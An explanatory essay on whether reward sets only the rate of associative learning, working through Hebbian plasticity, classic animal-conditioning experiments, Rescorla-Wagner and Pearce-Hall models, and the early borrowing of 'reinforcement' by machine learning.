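# Reward and reinforcement in neuroscience and machine learning: does reward set the rate of associative learning?

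## The terms and the claim to be tested

Psychology, neuroscience and machine learning all use the words "reward" and "reinforcement" but give them different meanings. To a psychologist or a neuroscientist, a reward is an event that an animal values, seeks or enjoys, such as food when it is hungry. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response, or of an association between two things, by whatever follows or accompanies it. The strengthening event need not be pleasant. In machine learning, a reward is a number that a program receives at every step, and the program's designers choose an algorithm meant to maximize the sum of these numbers. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward they bring.

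One account gives reward a much smaller role. It holds that brains learn mainly by linking things that occur together, and that reward or surprise only changes how fast the links form. If this is right, anyone who copies a brain mechanism into an artificial network under the name "reward" may be copying the wrong thing. The account is about connections between nerve cells, so this section defines the terms for those first.

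### Synapses, weights and learning rates

Neurons pass signals to one another at contact points called synapses. A brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the sending neuron's axon (its output cable) and triggers the release of a chemical into a narrow gap. The chemical binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, ion channels open, and the neuron's voltage shifts briefly. Gerstner explains in the textbook chapter *Hebbian Learning and Plasticity* that the size of this shift is a measure of the synapse's strength. Modellers write that strength as a single number, the connection weight w. Artificial networks also use weights but leave out the chemistry. The program multiplies a signal by the weight as it passes from one unit to the next.

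Most neuroscientists take changes in synaptic weights to be the physical basis of learning and memory. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) separates short-term changes, which last from milliseconds to minutes, from long-term ones. Gerstner describes how experimenters produce long-term changes in slices of brain tissue. They make the sending neuron fire 60 spikes at 20 per second and the receiving neuron fire 10 milliseconds after each one. The procedure takes three seconds, and the synapse stays stronger for minutes or hours. If the receiving neuron fires just before the sending one instead, the same number of spikes weakens the synapse. A slice of tissue cannot experience reward, so the order of firing can set the direction of a change without it.

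A neuromodulator is a brain chemical, such as dopamine, noradrenaline, acetylcholine or serotonin, that reaches many synapses and alters how they work or change. Gerstner considers whether neuromodulators are present during the stimulation an important difference between experiments on plasticity. If reward affects synapses across the brain, a neuromodulator is the obvious candidate for producing that effect.

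The learning rate, usually written η (the Greek letter eta), is the number that sets the size of each update to a weight. A single experience barely changes the weight when the learning rate is small, but can override the effect of many earlier ones when it is large.

Psychologists study learning at the level of behaviour and distinguish two procedures. In classical conditioning, a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does. For example, a tone sounds before food arrives, and after some repetitions a dog salivates at the tone. In instrumental conditioning, the animal's action produces the outcome. For example, a rat gets food only if it presses a lever.

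### Hebb's postulate

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that if the axon of cell A is near enough to excite cell B, and A repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing B, then A becomes more efficient at firing B. He attributed this to "some growth process or metabolic change" in one or both cells. Hebbian learning now means any change to a connection that depends on the joint activity of the two neurons it links, usually summarized as "fire together, wire together".

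The slogan leaves out causation. Gerstner points out that "takes part in firing" suggests A must help cause B's spike, not merely coincide with it. That reading fits the slice experiments, where the order of firing determined whether the synapse became stronger or weaker. Gerstner also identifies two properties that nearly every later version of the rule shares. It is local, because the change depends only on what is available at the synapse, and it needs both cells to be active.

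Such a rule can store a memory without any signal about good or bad outcomes. Gerstner's example is a person who sees a banana for the first time. Its shape, colour and smell activate different neurons at once, and the rule strengthens the connections among them. The next day the person glimpses a bent yellow patch behind another object. The patch activates a few of those neurons, which excite the rest through the strengthened connections, so the whole pattern returns.

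Hebb never wrote the principle as a formula. The simplest one that fits it is

Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y the activity of the receiving neuron, and Δw the change in the weight.

A well-known defect of this formula is that the weight can only rise, because firing rates, and therefore xy, cannot be negative. A larger weight also makes the receiving neuron respond more strongly, which makes the next increase larger still. Braun (2021), in lecture notes on Hebbian plasticity, describes this loop between connectivity and activity as a challenge for theory. For example, if a neuron has one input and its output is y = wx, with x = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 1.1. A weight that starts at 1 is about 2.6 after ten steps and about 117 after fifty.

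Hebb's original proposal had no provision for weakening a synapse, and modellers have since supplied several. A simple ceiling on the weight stops the explosion, but if synapses can only strengthen, all of them end up at the ceiling. The computer scientist Erkki Oja published a neater remedy in 1982:

Δw = η (xy − y²w)

The subtracted term grows with the weight. In the one-input neuron above, the update becomes ηw(1 − w²), which is positive when w is between 0 and 1 and negative when w is above 1, so the weight settles at 1. In a linear neuron with many inputs, Oja's rule brings the sum of the squared weights to 1, and some synapses can then strengthen only if others weaken. Oja's rule has no reward term, so an experimenter who sees a synapse weaken cannot conclude from that alone that a reward signal caused it.

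### Three jobs that reward could do

Tyulmankov's review covers Hebbian, supervised and reinforcement-based models, which use different signals to update a weight. Reward could affect the update in three different ways, and one synapse with x = y = 1 and η = 0.1 is enough to distinguish them. Under the plain Hebbian formula, the synapse's weight rises by 0.1.

Reward could act as a rate modifier, a non-negative signal that scales an update whose direction something else has set. Call the signal M and write

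Δw = η (1 + M) xy

The weight rises by 0.1 when M = 0, as before, and by 0.5 when M = 4. No permitted value of M makes the change negative, so in this formula the signal cannot weaken the synapse. If the underlying rule is Oja's, raising M makes an already weakening synapse weaken faster, but M still cannot turn a decrease into an increase or vice versa.

Surprise is suited to setting the learning rate because it measures how far an event departs from expectation, whether the event is better or worse, and so is never negative. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, in *Surprise-based learning*, argue that surprise can in principle improve learning by modulating the learning rate. One of their simulated agents estimates how likely a reward is in a reversal task, where the odds switch without warning. Learning faster just after a surprise makes sense there because the agent's old estimate has just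 gone out of date. Their demonstration is in a model and does not show what synapses in an animal do.

Reward could instead supply a signed teaching signal, which may be positive or negative and so helps determine the direction of the update. The standard example is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose an animal expects one drop of juice and gets half a drop. The error is −0.5. If that error multiplies the Hebbian term, the change in weight is 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The synapse weakens, although the neurons fired together and the animal got a reward. One and a half drops would have given a change of +0.05. The size of the surprise is 0.5 in both cases, so a rule that used only that size would produce the same weight change in both.

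In the textbook account, dopamine has this role. Paul Middlebrooks, host of the podcast *Brain Inspired* from The Transmitter (2024), summarised that account as saying that dopamine responds when an expected reward fails to come and when an unexpected one arrives. He was introducing Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, whose recent work reassesses the account. Braun's lecture notes describe reinforcement learning as using "a central teacher signal" and place it between supervised learning, where the inputs prescribe the activity, and unsupervised learning, where activity and connections shape each other freely.

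A single rule can contain both a rate modifier and a signed teaching signal. If surprise sets M to 4 while the prediction error is −0.5, the change is 0.1 × 5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. So an experiment in which surprise speeds up learning is good evidence for a rate modifier, but it doesn't count against a signed teaching signal.

Finally, reward could be the quantity to be maximised, the score by which someone judges the whole system. This quantity need not appear in the update. Suppose a designer runs a Hebbian network once with η = 0.1 and once with η = 0.2, adds up the reward from each run, and keeps the better setting. The designer is maximising reward, but in the first run the synapse with x = y = 1 still changes by 0.1 whatever the reward. Someone can know what the designer wants to maximise without knowing which number multiplies the update, so it is worth keeping the name for that number,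 the reinforcement signal, separate from "reward".

### The claim

A short version of the account that reward sets only the rate of learning appears in an online discussion of shard theory, an idea from AI research. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines it as a research programme on how training shapes the values of reinforcement-learning agents. A longer dispute about what reward does to a trained AI system grew up around the theory. David Udell's introduction, *Shard Theory: An Overview*, which appeared on the forum on 11 August 2022, applied the same ideas to people.

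Udell's central example is a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar activates reinforcement circuitry that the genome wired into the lower parts of the brain, and that circuitry strengthens whichever computations had just become active in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. Other events can "anti-reinforce" computations, so in the terms above, Udell gives the brain a signed teaching signal. Udell also thought reinforcement was too sparse to train a capable system alone, and proposed that the brain also learns by predicting its sensory input, for instance by guessing what lies at the edge of vision before looking at it.

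In the comments, Udell confirmed, when asked, that "reinforcement" in the post meant the same as "reward". A reader objected that the brain uses the two differently. According to the reader, brains rely primarily on associative learning, meaning Hebbian learning, and reward or surprise signals act like "optional modifiers to the learning rate". The reader added that surprisingly rewarding and surprisingly punishing events both temporarily raise the rate at which associations form. The reader thought people who want to carry the brain's learning functions over into machine learning need a common vocabulary, because machine learning had sometimes borrowed words from neuroscience for concepts that do not quite match. The reader cited no experiments but made four claims that can be checked against evidence.

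One claim is that learning in the brain is mainly associative, but "associative" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* explains that associationism in philosophy can be a theory of how organisms acquire concepts, response biases and even propositional knowledge. The teaching text *Associative Learning* more narrowly treats learning as the adjustment of a table of associative weights. It counts both Hebbian learning and error reduction as ways to adjust them, so a brain could be entirely associative in this sense and still depend on a signed error. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, defines an association as a measurable fact about how events are distributed in time, rather than a connection in the brain. For Gallistel, associative learning consists of perceiving such facts and deciding to act on them.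 Evidence that animals learn which things go together fits all these views, so support for the reader's Hebbian version has to come from the way synapses change.

The reader also held that reward and surprise alter the rate of learning, which implies that they do not alter its direction. The cleanest test is to keep the activity of both neurons fixed and vary only the reward or surprise signal. If the synapse then switches from strengthening to weakening, the signal does more than set a rate. Behaviour is harder to interpret, because animals could treat good and bad events differently even if the signal only set the rate. In classical conditioning, a tone that comes before a shock and a tone that comes before food could each form a stronger link given the same surprise, and the animal would freeze at one and salivate at the other because the tones are linked to different events. Instrumental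 conditioning is harder to explain this way. When a lever press brings a shock, a stronger link between the press and the shock does not by itself make the rat press less. Something else has to turn the link into avoidance, and a defender of the account has to say what that is without reintroducing a signal whose sign sets the direction of learning.

A modulating signal is "optional" if a synapse can learn without it. In the formula η(1 + M)xy, a synapse with no modulating signal still learns at the basic rate of 0.1. If the 1 is removed, leaving ηMxy, the same synapse does not change when M = 0. In both formulas M is non-negative and affects only the rate, but in the second it is necessary for learning. Three-factor rules, which combine the activity of the two neurons with a modulating signal, can take either form. An experimenter can try to tell them apart by blocking the neuromodulator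 and checking whether the association still forms. If it does, this is only weak evidence that the signal is optional when another neuromodulator can replace the blocked one. The answer may also differ between brain regions or kinds of task.

The last claim is that the two fields use "reward" and "reinforcement" differently enough to mislead people who translate between them. The exchange under Udell's post is a small piece of evidence for it, since a psychologist would distinguish the event from the strengthening it causes, and Udell used one word for both. But a difference in usage does harm only if it leads someone to build the wrong mechanism or make a wrong prediction. This claim is independent of the other three, because the reader could be wrong about synapses and still be right that the shared words mislead people.

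## Reward, reinforcement and surprise in animal psychology, 1898 to 1980

### From satisfaction to reinforcement

Psychologists took about half a century to distinguish a reward from the strengthening it causes. In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments in which he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put food outside. In one box, pulling a loop of cord opened the door. At first a cat clawed at everything until it happened to pull the loop. Its escape times fell only gradually over repeated trials, so Thorndike concluded that it had not reasoned its way out.

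In 1911 Thorndike called his explanation the law of effect. Satisfaction after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, and discomfort weakens it. The situation and the response occur together in both cases, so the consequence acts as a signed teaching signal that sets the direction of the change. Thorndike could not observe a cat's satisfaction, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

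Thorndike later gave up the half of the law that covered punishment. Around 1930 he asked people to choose the English meaning of a Spanish word from five options, then told them "right" or "wrong". Hearing "right" made people more likely to repeat a choice, but hearing "wrong" hardly made them less likely to. He concluded that punishment does not directly weaken a connection. The revised law is closer to the account that reward only scales learning, since the reward signal can no longer be negative. But "wrong" is a very mild punishment, and stronger punishments do suppress behaviour.

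The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov used the word "reinforcement" in his work on classical conditioning. He called food an unconditioned stimulus because it makes a dog salivate without training. He called a bell that makes the dog salivate only after training a conditioned stimulus. Pavlov reinforced this conditioned reflex by following the bell with food. When he rang the bell repeatedly without food, the salivation faded, which is called extinction. Schultz (2006), in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward*, points out that Pavlov defined a reward by the change it produces in behaviour, not by the dog's feelings. Pavlov could also reinforce a salivary reflex by putting dilute acid in the dog's mouth, which was presumably unpleasant.

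Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, tried to find what all reinforcers have in common. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he proposed that deprivation creates drives such as hunger and thirst, and that a consequence reinforces a response if it reduces a drive. Each reinforced repetition strengthens a habit. Hull's theory already separated what an animal has learned from what it does, because the tendency to act depends on habit strength multiplied by the current drive. A rat that is not hungry will therefore not run to a food box, even if it has a strong habit of doing so.

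Drive reduction failed as a general definition because animals work for things that reduce no obvious drive. Schultz's example is saccharin, which has no nutritional value but still increases behaviour. John Staddon's textbook *Adaptive Behavior and Learning* adds that rats explore new places, and that a rat that gets a weak shock for pressing a lever is likely to press it again. A theory that adds a new drive for each exception, such as one for curiosity and another for sweetness, predicts very little.

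B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer as any consequence that makes the response it follows more frequent, and stopped looking for a property that all reinforcers share. His account did not need intentions, goals or consciousness. It also covered events that people would not ordinarily call rewards. If pressing a lever switches off a shock, and the rat then presses more often, the end of the shock has reinforced pressing. Skinner called this negative reinforcement, where "negative" means that the response removes something. "Reinforcement" now named an effect on behaviour, but many behavioural scientists went on using it as a synonym for "reward", which in everyday speech still meant something pleasant.

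### Whether Skinner's definition is circular

Critics accused Skinner of circular reasoning. They said he explained a rat's more frequent lever pressing by calling food a reinforcer, but identified food as a reinforcer because the rat pressed more often. The teaching text *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* sums up Skinner's view as "Reinforcement is whatever has an effect" and adds that most people find this unsatisfactory. The definition is harmless as a label and becomes circular only when someone uses it to explain why behaviour changed.

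In 1950, the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a way to avoid this circularity. An experimenter can identify a reinforcer in one situation and predict its effect in another. If food pellets increase lever pressing, then giving them after left turns in a maze should increase left turns. This prediction isn't circular because it can fail, but it assumes that whatever reinforces one response will reinforce others.

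David Premack's experiments undermined that assumption and supplied a better test. His *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom* states that, in any pair of activities, the more probable one will reward the less probable one, and the less probable one will punish the more probable one. To find out which is more probable, the experimenter gives the animal free access to both before any training and records how long it spends on each. The prediction therefore does not depend on the result it is meant to explain.

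In 1958 Premack put a pinball machine next to a dispenser of chocolate candies and let first graders use both freely. The 61% who spent more time playing than eating ate five candies on average. When Premack let some of these children play only if they ate, their average rose to 26. Others from this group had to play in order to eat, and they did not play more. The children who had preferred eating showed the opposite pattern. Eating therefore reinforced playing in some children and was reinforced by playing in others.

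Premack got the same reversal in rats. Rats with plenty of water spent more time running in a wheel than drinking, and when they had to drink to unlock the wheel, they drank three or four times as much as before. A little thirst made drinking the more probable activity, and the rats then ran in order to drink. In a study of four monkeys, access to a lever increased the turning of a crank, which the monkeys liked less than the lever, but did not increase their use of a hinged door, which they liked more. Whether the lever is a reinforcer therefore depends on the response it is supposed to reinforce.

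James Terhune, Premack's student, tested punishment in the 1970s. His rats were mildly thirsty, so they were most likely to drink, less likely to run and least likely to press a lever. In one condition, a motor forced the rat to run whenever it pressed the lever, and in the other, whenever it drank. The rats pressed more in the first condition and drank less in the second. The effect of forced running therefore depended on which response it followed.

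William Timberlake and James Allison argued in 1974 for an exception to Premack's rule, where a less preferred activity can work as a reinforcer if the arrangement keeps the animal from doing it as much as usual. Suppose a rat with free access runs for 300 seconds and drinks for 60, and then has to run for ten seconds to earn each second of drinking. If it still runs for 300 seconds, it gets only half its usual drinking time, so it may run more even though it already preferred running. The modified rule is still not circular, because the experimenter can measure the usual amounts beforehand. However, both versions predict how an animal divides its time under a restriction. When Premack removed the restriction, his rats went back to their original amounts of each activity, so his results do not show how a connection in the brain changes.

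### Learning without food in a maze

Thorndike and Hull treated reinforcement as a condition for learning. In their view, a hungry rat learns a maze because food at the end strengthens its correct turns. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, supporters of this kind of theory compared the animal to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming sensory signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought rats learned what leads to what and used that knowledge when they had a reason to.

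In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze, one trial a day, and counted wrong turns. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day. The second never found food. The third found food only from day 11 onwards. If learning required food, the third group should have improved slowly after day 11, as the first group had from day 1.

The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors, while the never-fed rats improved only a little over the 17 days. The third group performed like the never-fed rats through day 11, when they first found food at the end of that day's run. On day 12 they did as well as the always-fed group, as the textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, notes that they even surpassed it. Because one meal could not have taught them the maze, they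 must have learned it on the earlier runs. Tolman called this latent learning because it had not shown in their behaviour.

Another experiment that Ormrod describes supports the distinction between learning and performance. Elliott trained some rats with bran mash, which rats love, and others with sunflower seeds. The first group ran faster. On the tenth day Elliott switched the first group to sunflower seeds, and they soon ran more slowly than the rats that had received seeds all along. If reward only strengthened a habit, a poorer reward would have strengthened it less, but it should not have made these rats slower than the others. Their expectation of a better reward affected how they ran.

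Tolman and Honzik's experiment shows that rats could learn the maze without food, and that errors alone were a poor measure of what they knew. It does not prove that learning needs no reinforcement. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and listed that conclusion among their persistent errors. *Tell me why*, a recent article on episodic memory, explains the slight improvement in the never-fed rats by suggesting that leaving the maze may have been a small reward in itself. A defender of Hull could say that this small reward built the habit and that food then gave the rats a reason to use it.

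Later experiments found that the kind of exploration affects later learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reviews a study by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze until they reached the empty place that would later hold food. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters lifted them out wherever they were. The first group later learned fastest, and the second still did better than rats with no exploration. These results fit the idea that unrewarded rats learn about routes, but also the idea that leaving the maze is rewarding, since the first group always left it from the future food location.

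Menezes and colleagues reproduced this ordering in a simulated agent. The agent learned how often each place tends to follow another, a record called a successor representation, and stored reward separately. It explored for 50 trials without reward, then received a reward of 5 at the goal for another 50. To see why it then improved so quickly, suppose a left turn at some junction predicts 0.9 future visits to the goal and a right turn predicts 0.2, with later visits counting for less. The value of each turn is its predicted visits multiplied by the reward. Without reward, both values are 0, so the agent has no reason to go left. With a reward of 5, the values become 4.5 and 1, so the agent favours the left turn without having learned anything more about the maze's layout.

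The agent learned these visit counts from signed errors, using a machine learning method called temporal-difference learning. If a place followed less often than predicted, the count went down. So latent learning is good evidence that animals can learn without an obvious reward, but it is not evidence that they do so by Hebb's rule.

Tolman also argued that rats build a map that lets them take shortcuts they have never used. In his best-known test, from 1946, rats that found their usual path blocked mostly chose an alley leading towards the food. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves combined the results of later studies and found that the experiment replicates poorly. Latent learning does not depend on such a map, because a rat can know which turn leads to which alley without being able to work out a shortcut.

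### Three effects of the same food

In a 2011 chapter on inferring reward from behaviour, the psychologist Norman White argued that "reinforcement" covers at least three processes: a reinforcer makes the animal approach it or withdraw from it, produces a pleasant or unpleasant state, and strengthens memories that form at around the same time, whatever they are about. Dopamine researchers make a related distinction between liking and wanting.

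White's example is a hungry rat that runs faster and faster towards food at the end of a runway. The food may have strengthened a link between the sight of the runway and the act of running. The runway may have become a conditioned stimulus that attracts the rat. Or the rat may have learned that running leads to something it enjoys. Running speed alone does not distinguish between these possibilities, and most lever experiments have the same problem.

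Some procedures better separate the view that reward strengthens responses from the view that animals learn to expect reward. In one, two groups of rats learn to run down a runway for food, which the first group finds on every trial and the second on half. When the food stops, the second group keeps running for longer. If food simply strengthened the running response, the first group should run for longer, because it received twice as many reinforcements. The result makes sense if the rats formed expectations, since a few trials without food would not surprise rats that had found the runway empty half the time.

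Approach can also develop when the animal's actions do not produce the reward. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a disc on the wall of a pigeon's cage and then gave the bird food, whatever it did. After about 50 pairings the pigeons reliably pecked the disc. The food might have accidentally reinforced pecks that came just before it, so in 1969 David and Harriet Williams arranged for a peck to cancel the food. Pigeons that had already learned to peck the disc kept pecking more than control birds did, even though pecking now prevented them from getting food. This would be hard to explain with a theory in which animals repeat only rewarded actions.

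The third process, which White calls memory modulation, is the closest thing in animal psychology to a modifier of learning rate. In a 1974 study by Joseph Huston and colleagues, hungry mice received a shock when they stepped down from a platform, and some of them got food shortly afterwards. The next time, the mice that had been fed stayed on the platform longer, whereas they should have stepped down sooner if the food had rewarded stepping down. The food apparently strengthened their memory of the shock. White reports that unpleasant reinforcers strengthen memories in the same way, so whether the reinforcer was pleasant or unpleasant did not determine the direction of learning here.

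This finding supports part of the LessWrong reader's account, that both good and bad events can make associations form more strongly. But the shock had already determined what the mice would learn. The experiment does not show that the brain learns everything this way, which is why White kept modulation separate from learning about rewards.

### Blocking

Leon Kamin brought surprise into the theory of conditioning with an experiment he reported in the late 1960s. His rats pressed a lever for food, and he measured their fear of a cue by how much it reduced their pressing. He divided the number of presses during the cue by the total during the cue and an equal period before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

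One group of rats heard a noise followed by a shock 16 times. Then the noise and a light came on together, followed by the same shock, eight times. A control group received only the eight trials with both cues. Kamin then presented the light alone to both groups. The control rats almost stopped pressing, with a suppression ratio of about 0.05. The first group had a ratio of about 0.45, so they hardly feared the light. Their earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

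Co-occurrence alone cannot explain this difference, because the light came before the shock eight times in both groups. A Hebbian account could explain it if an expected shock excited the receiving neurons less than an unexpected one, because the product of the two activities would then be smaller in the blocked group. But in that case some other process has already compared the shock with what the rat expected, and the Hebbian rule uses the result.

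Kamin suggested that an animal searches its recent memory for a cause only when an outcome surprises it. He tested this by making the shock stronger when he added the light. This made the shock surprising again, and the rats learned to fear the light.

We cannot tell from blocking alone whether surprise has a sign. If surprise is the rate modifier M in the rule ηMxy, a fully expected shock gives M = 0, and the light gains no associative strength. Under the rule η(1 + M)xy, the light still gains strength at the basic rate on each of the eight trials, so blocking should be weak. Strong blocking is therefore evidence against the second rule, in which surprise only speeds up learning, but not against the first, in which learning requires surprise.

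Blocking is less dependable than many textbooks suggest. In 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to obtain it in rodents, although their procedures closely followed published ones. Many laboratories have found blocking, so the effect is probably real, but a theory that predicts complete blocking under all conditions is wrong.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into a formula:

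ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, roughly how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔV is its change on one trial. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the outcome, and together they act as a learning rate. λ is the largest total strength the outcome can support, and is 0 if no outcome occurs. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The part in brackets is therefore a prediction error, what happened minus what the cues together predicted.

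If αβ = 0.3 and λ = 1 in Kamin's experiment, the noise predicts nothing on the first trial, so the error is 1 and the noise gains 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7 and the gain is 0.21. After 16 trials the noise has a strength of about 0.997. The light then appears with the noise. Its strength starts at 0, so the total prediction is still 0.997 and the error is only 0.003. The light gains about 0.001 on its first trial and has a strength of about 0.002 after all eight.

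In the control group both cues start at 0. On the first trial each gains 0.3, which makes the total 0.6. The error on the second trial is 0.4, so each gains another 0.12. After eight trials each has a strength of almost 0.5. In the other group the light also came before the same shock eight times, but its final strength is about 0.002.

The same rule explains another case in which pairing a cue with an outcome does not produce learning. In 1968 Rescorla gave rats shocks that were equally likely with or without a tone. The rats did not learn to fear the tone, although many shocks had occurred during it. An outcome has to be more frequent when the cue is present than when it is absent, which Schultz calls the contingency requirement. Rescorla and Wagner treated the cage as a cue that is always present. In their account, the cage comes to predict the shocks and so blocks learning about the tone.

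The error in this rule can be negative, unlike a rate modifier. If a cue with a strength of 1 appears without its outcome, the error is −1 and the cue's strength falls by 0.3, which is how the rule explains extinction. A defender of Hebbian learning might answer that extinction happens when the cue and outcome stop occurring together, and that a Hebbian rule with some form of decay would also produce it.

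That answer does not work for a less familiar prediction. If a noise and a light are trained separately with the same shock until each has a strength of 1, and are then presented together before that shock, their combined prediction is 2. But λ is still 1, so the error is −1 and each cue drops to 0.7. On the next trial the combined prediction is 1.4 and each cue drops to 0.58. Both associations weaken even though the shock follows the cues every time. Rescorla reported this effect, now known as overexpectation, in 1970. If the signal could only scale the strengthening that comes from pairing, these trials should not have weakened the cues.

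Overexpectation is good behavioural evidence for a signed error, but Ralph Miller and colleagues have offered another explanation. They argue that animals may learn simple associations by contiguity and then compare the cues when deciding how to respond. A cue could then have less effect on behaviour without losing any associative strength. Tolman drew the same distinction between learning and performance in his maze experiments. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also treats extinction as erasing an association, but Pavlov had already seen an extinguished response return after a rest, so some of the original learning must survive.

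### What sets the rate

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives each cue a fixed learning rate. This conflicts with latent inhibition, which Robert Lubow and Ulric Moore described in 1959. They repeatedly showed sheep and goats a stimulus that had no consequence, and the animals were then slow to associate it with a shock. Under the rule, the animals should have learned nothing from those first presentations, because the stimulus predicted nothing and nothing followed, so the error was 0. But they must have learned something about the stimulus that made it harder to learn about later.

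A cue's associability is how readily it enters into new associations. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that a cue gains associability when it predicts an outcome better than the other cues present, and loses it otherwise. In his model, an animal compares |λ − V|, the size of the prediction error based on one cue alone, with the error based on the others. Suppose a shock with λ = 1 follows a tone with a strength of 0.8 and a light with a strength of 0.1. The tone's error is 0.2 and the light's is 0.9, so the tone gains associability and the light loses it. Mackintosh still used a signed error to change the associations themselves.

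The best evidence for his idea comes from animals that have to learn which features matter. In 1969, Mackintosh and Lydia Little trained pigeons with displays that varied in colour and in the angle of a line. For some birds colour signalled food, and for others the angle did. They then introduced new colours and new angles. Birds learned the new problem faster if the relevant feature was the same as before. They had apparently learned to attend to that feature, since associations with the old colours or angles cannot easily explain the benefit.

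John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 1980. An animal has little left to learn about a cue whose consequences it already knows, they reasoned, so it should attend to cues whose consequences have recently surprised it. In their model the associability of a cue on one trial is the size of the surprise on the trial before:

αₙ = |λₙ₋₁ − ΣVₙ₋₁|

When the outcome occurs, the association grows by Sαλ, where S depends on the intensity of the cue. This step involves no subtraction, so it can never weaken the association.

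Suppose a tone comes before food, with S = 0.2, λ = 1 and a starting associability of 1. Four trials go like this:

| Trial | Associability | Gain | Prediction after the trial | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The surprise in each row becomes the associability in the next, so the tone's associability is 0.44 at the start of trial 5. If food comes as usual, the surprise is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, and associability falls to 0.32. If no food comes, the surprise is 0.68, and associability rises to 0.68. The animal then learns more than twice as fast from the next pairing, which adds 0.136 instead of 0.064.

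This is close to the account that reward and surprise only change the rate of learning, but the timing differs, because surprise raises associability on the following trial. The reader on LessWrong described surprising events as speeding up associations when they occur, which fits Kamin's suggestion better.

Pearce and Hall still had to explain why a tone without food makes an animal expect food less. They proposed a second, inhibitory association between the tone and the absence of food, which opposes the first. On the missed trial above, this second association grows by 0.2 × 0.44 × 0.68, or about 0.06, and the net prediction falls from 0.68 to 0.62. Neither association ever shrinks, but the sign of the error still determines which one grows, because the inhibitory association grows only when the outcome falls short of the prediction. A brain could work this way without any signal going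 below zero, by using separate connections for outcomes that are better and worse than predicted.

Hall and Pearce had found evidence for their view in 1979. They first gave rats many pairings of a tone with a weak shock, then switched to a stronger shock. These rats learned about the stronger shock more slowly than rats for which the tone was new. This is hard to explain with Mackintosh's theory, because the tone had been the best available predictor and should have had high associability. In an experiment published in 1982, Hall and Pearce left out the weak shock on a few trials just before the switch, and the rats then learned faster. Omitting a shock is pleasant if anything, so this is good evidence that surprise can raise the learning rate whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

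Blocking is harder for both theories of associability to explain. A light that has just appeared beside a trained noise has had no chance to lose associability, so it should gain strength normally on the first trial. With the numbers above, it gains 0.2 in the Pearce-Hall model. Its associability falls sharply only after that trial, because nothing surprising happened. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts blocking from the first trial. Mackintosh reported in 1975 that he found no blocking after a single trial, but Ralph Miller and two colleagues found it in 1982. Their result suggests that changes in associability cannot be the whole explanation.

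Hybrid models combine the successful parts of earlier models. Mike Le Pelley's 2004 model uses a shared prediction error and both kinds of change in associability, so an animal learns faster about a cue that has been a good predictor and also about one that has recently been followed by surprise. The two effects can coexist because an animal has to decide both which cues to use and how quickly to revise what it believes about them. Such a model has more free parameters than any of the models it combines, so it can fit more results without necessarily explaining them.

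A simpler hybrid, which later researchers used to study the brain, takes the direction of learning from Rescorla and Wagner and the rate from Pearce and Hall:

ΔV = κα(λ − V)

After each trial, α moves part of the way towards |λ − V|, the size of the error on that trial. Let κ = 0.5, and suppose a tone has a strength (V) of 0.8 and an associability (α) of 0.2. If the food stops, the error on the first trial without it is −0.8, and the tone loses 0.08 of its strength. If α then moves halfway towards 0.8, it becomes 0.5. On the second trial without food the error is smaller, at −0.72, but the tone loses 0.18. With a fixed learning rate it would have lost 0.072, less than on the first trial. An experimenter can therefore look for an effect of the unsigned error in the acceleration of the loss, and for an effect of the signed error in the fall of the prediction.

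## How machine learning took over the two words, 1954 to 2018

### Early learning machines

The first designs for learning machines copied Thorndike's law of effect. In a 1948 report, the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine has no fixed action for a situation, it picks one at random and records it tentatively. A pain signal cancels all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

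The word "reinforcement" followed in 1954, when Marvin Minsky's doctoral dissertation described an analog machine made of "Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators". Minsky meant these parts to resemble the brain's modifiable synapses. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) trace the psychological use of the word to the 1927 English translation of Pavlov's book on conditioned reflexes. Engineers began writing about "reinforcement learning" in the 1960s. By then Minsky had named credit assignment, the problem that most of the field's methods try to solve. For example, a chess player who wins after forty moves knows the result but not which moves led to it.

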